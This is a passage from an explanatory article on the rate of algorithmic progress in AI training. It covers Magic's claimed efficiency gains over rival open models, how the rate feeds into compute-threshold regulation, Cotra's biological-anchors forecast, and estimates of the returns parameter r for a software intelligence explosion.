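Nesov thinks part of the recent fall is algorithmic, and estimates that methods introduced in 2026 multiply effective compute by about 3. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with the new methods could then match it with about 10²⁶. Both the multiplier and the figure for Fable 5.0 are guesses based on the loss curves and Anthropic's prices.

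### Claims of efficiency over other developers

Some smaller developers publish plots of loss against compute that compare their models directly with their rivals'. The largest claim is from Magic, a startup that builds coding models, which reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight base model, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

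Magic says the matching run used around half of GPT-3's training compute, which would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and cost around $0.5 million. That implies roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the DeepSeek model. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute as the matching run, and this model had a lower loss than every open base model in the comparison. Magic calculates that matching it with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

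To get these figures, Magic trained models of increasing size with its own recipe, measured their loss in bits per byte and fitted a scaling law. The gain over a rival is the rival's training compute divided by the compute at which Magic's curve reaches the same loss. It varies a great deal with the text:

| Test text | Gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gain over Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 31x |
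| Recent research papers | 45x | 41x |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 127x | 58x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 108x |
| Engineering papers | 48x | 49x |
| Physics papers | 29x | 29x |
| Mathematics papers | 21x | 16x |

Magic took several steps to make the comparison fair. The test code came from its own codebase and private codebases it had bought from other startups, and Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data. It prepared the test papers with different software than it uses for training data, because a model can learn the quirks of a particular program. Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, checked the rival models' scores on its own system.

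These precautions guard against copied text but not against a better match between training data and test. Magic wants to build the best model for coding and automated AI research, and it chose its data accordingly. It says it gives lower priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people. The gain of 120x on computer science papers, compared with 21x on mathematics papers, may partly reflect that choice. The 127x gain on mathematics problems has another possible cause. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model wrote the test solutions, so a base model trained on more AI-written text would predict them better.

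Even a small advantage of this kind would change the result a lot. On private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Magic's matching run both had a loss of 0.202 bits per byte, and Magic's larger run reached 0.194. If the test code suited Magic's training data and this lowered Magic's losses by 4%, the larger run would only have matched DeepSeek's model without that advantage, and the gain would be about 5x instead of about 50x. Ho and colleagues' WikiText example showed that data can have much larger effects than 4%, so the "more than 10x" in Magic's title is a safer figure than the 50x.

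Magic says the gain comes from tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but doesn't give the size of each. It also found that many ideas that speed up tiny models in the NanoGPT speedrun did not help large ones, which supports the doubts about using the contest to estimate progress in large models.

Magic has an obvious interest in the result. It does not have the 100,000 chips that it associates with the largest developers, so its plans depend on needing far less compute than they do. Its measurements also exclude those developers' best models, because the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not public.

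A 50x gain over a rival measures the gap between two developers at about the same time, not a yearly rate. Progress at 3x a year would take about three and a half years to produce a 50x gain, and about two years to produce even a 10x gain. The size of the gap supports Whitfill's criticism of statistical fits. If Magic's figures are even roughly right, developers differ by more than a year of progress at that rate, so an estimate of the rate can depend heavily on whose models are in the data.

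Magic reads the developers' own publications as indicating gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5x for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 3.3x for Meta's Muse Spark. If gains carry over from one test to another, Magic's 31x over Kimi K2 on private code would make its recipe about 12 times as efficient as Kimi K3's and 9 times as efficient as Muse Spark's. Moonshot and Meta also have reasons to present their new models favourably. Meta's baseline is another company's model, so the 3.3x includes any difference that already existed between the two companies.

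Kimi K3's figure comes closest to a yearly rate, because Moonshot made both K3 and the model it is compared with, Kimi K2. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and published the K3 paper in July 2026, so a 2.5x gain between them is about 2.5x a year. That is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but it covers one company over one year.

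## How forecasts use the rate

At 1.68x a year, the rate from the 2020 study of image classifiers, the compute needed for an existing ability falls a hundredfold in about 8.9 years. At 3x a year it takes 4.2 years, and at 10x only 2 years. The formula is:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Forecasts of the most capable models are less sensitive to the rate, because growth in training compute also makes those models more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute grew up to a millionfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that actual training compute grows 4.5x a year. The last column below shows how long another millionfold increase in effective compute would take if actual compute keeps growing at that pace.

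| Yearly factor from algorithms | Hundredfold fall in compute for an existing ability | Millionfold growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 8.9 years | 6.8 years |
| 3x | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 10x | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |

### Thresholds set in operations

Some laws and proposed treaties regulate AI models according to the number of operations used to train them. These thresholds are fixed, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP because lawmakers consider models of that size dangerous. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could train an equally able model with 10²³ FLOP about four years later, and the law would not apply to it. To keep covering the same ability, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by three every year, and the law would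 then apply to more and more developers. The relevant rate is that of catch-up progress, which may be faster than frontier progress.

A hard cap on training runs also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 500 times the limit. Developers who obeyed the cap would match the abilities of today's largest runs after 5.7 years at 3x a year, 2.7 years at 10x, or 12 years at 1.68x. The proposal therefore also restricts research on algorithms, a measure it describes as controversial.

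Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements weaken the case for restricting research, because progress under a compute cap would be slower than the historical trend. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a rate of 1.9x a year for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, catching up would take almost ten years, though this is only an illustration because the cap is a million times higher.

A plan called AI 2040 would do the opposite, letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. On this view that looks less promising, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. In Forethought's example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss.

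### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) shows how much a long-range forecast can depend on the rate. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the method's name. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the median estimates run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and centre on 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP.

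The second step was to project when that much compute would become affordable, given trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending. The combined forecast gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, which is a gain of 1.4x to 1.2x a year. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who reported halving times of 16 months for image classifiers and 13 months for optimization software. She also used a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

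Cotra then lengthened these times for two reasons, which Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes from the report. Researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the forecast and that readers might reasonably adjust it in either direction.

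In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander identifies Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress as the main reason her forecast now looks too late. He compares her rate, about 1.3x a year, with Epoch AI's 3.0x. On a logarithmic scale, a little under a third of that gap comes from Cotra's decision to lower the 1.68x rate for image classifiers to 1.3x. The rest is the difference between 1.68x and 3.0x.

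Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's results support this weakly, because the rate varied tenfold only at their most extreme target. A difference between images and language is at least as plausible an explanation.

A simplified calculation shows what the input is worth. Roughly twelve powers of ten separate GPT-3's training compute from the middle of Cotra's range. By Alexander's figures, the forecast had effective compute growing 3.6x a year, which leaves about 2.8x for spending and chips once the 1.3x for algorithms is removed. Keeping the 2.8x and changing only the algorithmic rate gives:

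| Algorithmic progress | Years to cross twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 21 |
| 1.68x a year | 18 |
| 3x a year | 13 |
| 10x a year | 8 |

Cotra's full model would respond less than this. She expected growth in spending to slow and capped the total gain from algorithms at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. At 10x a year, algorithms would reach the lowest cap in two years.

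Alexander also reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model. The median date moved from 2043 to 2030, but Crox also changed other inputs, so faster algorithmic progress accounts for only part of the 13-year shift.

Marius Hobbhahn had already made a smaller correction in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which used a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, or about 1.5x to 1.7x a year. That is faster than Cotra's value but far below 3x.

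The algorithmic rate doesn't always have the largest effect on the forecast. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records made predictions that implied a halving time of 1.6 years for image classification, which is shorter than Cotra assumed. Yet Hadshar found that putting their predictions into the model moved the median to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow more slowly and chip prices to fall more slowly. Lengthening their halving time to 2.7 years, to allow for the narrow benchmark, made little further difference. But that only lowers the rate from about 1.5x to 1.3x a year, a much smaller change than from 1.3x to 3x.

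### The returns parameter r

Another group of forecasts concerns what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. Better software would then allow the same chips to run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. A "software intelligence explosion" is the case where this loop keeps accelerating without more chips. In the usual model, the outcome depends on the returns to research:

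r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, which the system writes in two months. The same chips can then run two copies of the system. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If the second pattern continued without limit,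 progress would become infinite after eight months, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit, would have to stop it.

The relation between successive doublings is:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but progress can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

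Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. They used logarithmic growth rates of 1.3 a year for spending on compute and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. Research effort therefore grew at about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at 1.1, the equivalent of 3x a year, so r was about 0.96. Other rates of algorithmic progress give different results:

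| Algorithmic progress | Logarithmic growth rate | r | r with compute for experiments held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x a year | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3x a year | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10x a year | 2.30 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Going from 3x to 10x a year raises r from just below the threshold to well above it. r only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor, though Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter describes the increase as several-fold.

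The last column allows for a bottleneck in chips, since automation would multiply researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If extra researchers can partly make up for scarce chips, Ho and Whitfill's formula cuts r by a factor of three. Efficiency would then have to improve by about 30x a year for r to exceed 1. If research cannot keep growing without more chips, the loop fails whatever the value of r.

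Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips omits ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly, so including universities would raise the estimate of r. Counting published papers instead gave central estimates of r above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, though all are very uncertain.

AI labour may bias the estimate the other way. An analyst who counts employees but not the work of AI systems will underestimate recent growth in research effort, and so overestimate r. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing research. That doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and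 novelist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so.

### Gains that came from larger training runs

The usual estimates of r assume that all of the measured gain came from research. If some of it came from using existing inventions in larger training runs, which is possible when improvements depend on scale, those estimates are too high. Compute would stay roughly constant during a software intelligence explosion, so that part of the gain would disappear. Epoch AI's newsletter gives this as a reason to think an explosion is less likely, even though a faster measured rate is a reason to think it is more likely. Anson Ho, its author, leans towards thinking compute bottlenecks are strong but doesn't think they rule out an explosion.

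Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier. Training compute grows only modestly in that time, so it can't inflate the gain by much.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP. The company would therefore calculate a gain of:

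10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3x

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. This smaller model performs less well, and matching it with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5x

The second figure is the right one for r. The first is 3.3x before rounding, so using the second lowers the logarithmic growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it could matter near the threshold. With Ho and Whitfill's figure for research effort, r would fall from 1.05 to 0.80.

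Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the correction could be somewhat larger. Tripling compute multiplied the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.5. If all of a year's improvements depended on scale that strongly, the 3.3x would fall to 2.2x.

Davidson's reply also covers only one way of measuring progress, which he guesses companies use. The 3x in Ho and Whitfill's calculation comes from Ho and colleagues' fit, which covers 11 years of rapid growth in compute. Davidson's argument is no reason to think the distortion is small in that fit.

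Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that larger runs may allow improvements that don't exist at smaller scales. If an explosion began when runs had reached 10³² FLOP rather than 10²⁷, there might be many more of these improvements to find, so past progress at a fixed scale may be a poor guide.

### Experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments would now add more. They suggest measuring three things:

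- **The share of progress that comes from data.** Researchers would control which algorithms and datasets each model uses. A large share for data could make an explosion less likely, though AI systems might also learn to produce better data.
- **The dependence of research on compute.** Researchers would receive compute budgets at random, and the experimenters would compare how much each group improved its algorithms. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, scarce chips would be less of an obstacle.
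- **The transfer of methods from small runs to large ones.** If small runs reliably identify the methods that work at scale, automated researchers could make progress with fewer expensive tests.

Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and datasets has since addressed the first question, but only for small models. Nobody has published a randomized test of compute budgets at a leading developer. Testing transfer at the largest scale would take a full-sized training run, which few organizations can afford. Ho and Whitfill also warn that forecasters could put good data into a wrong model of research. Phil Trammell offers one possible correction in a report Epoch AI published in July 2026, where he argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining the work of millions of AI researchers could delay an explosion.

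Davidson's second calculation needs less compute than a new frontier run. In his example, the company has to train its new recipe once more at a third of the scale. It also needs the older recipe's scaling curve, which it may already have. He asks AI companies to publish the results.
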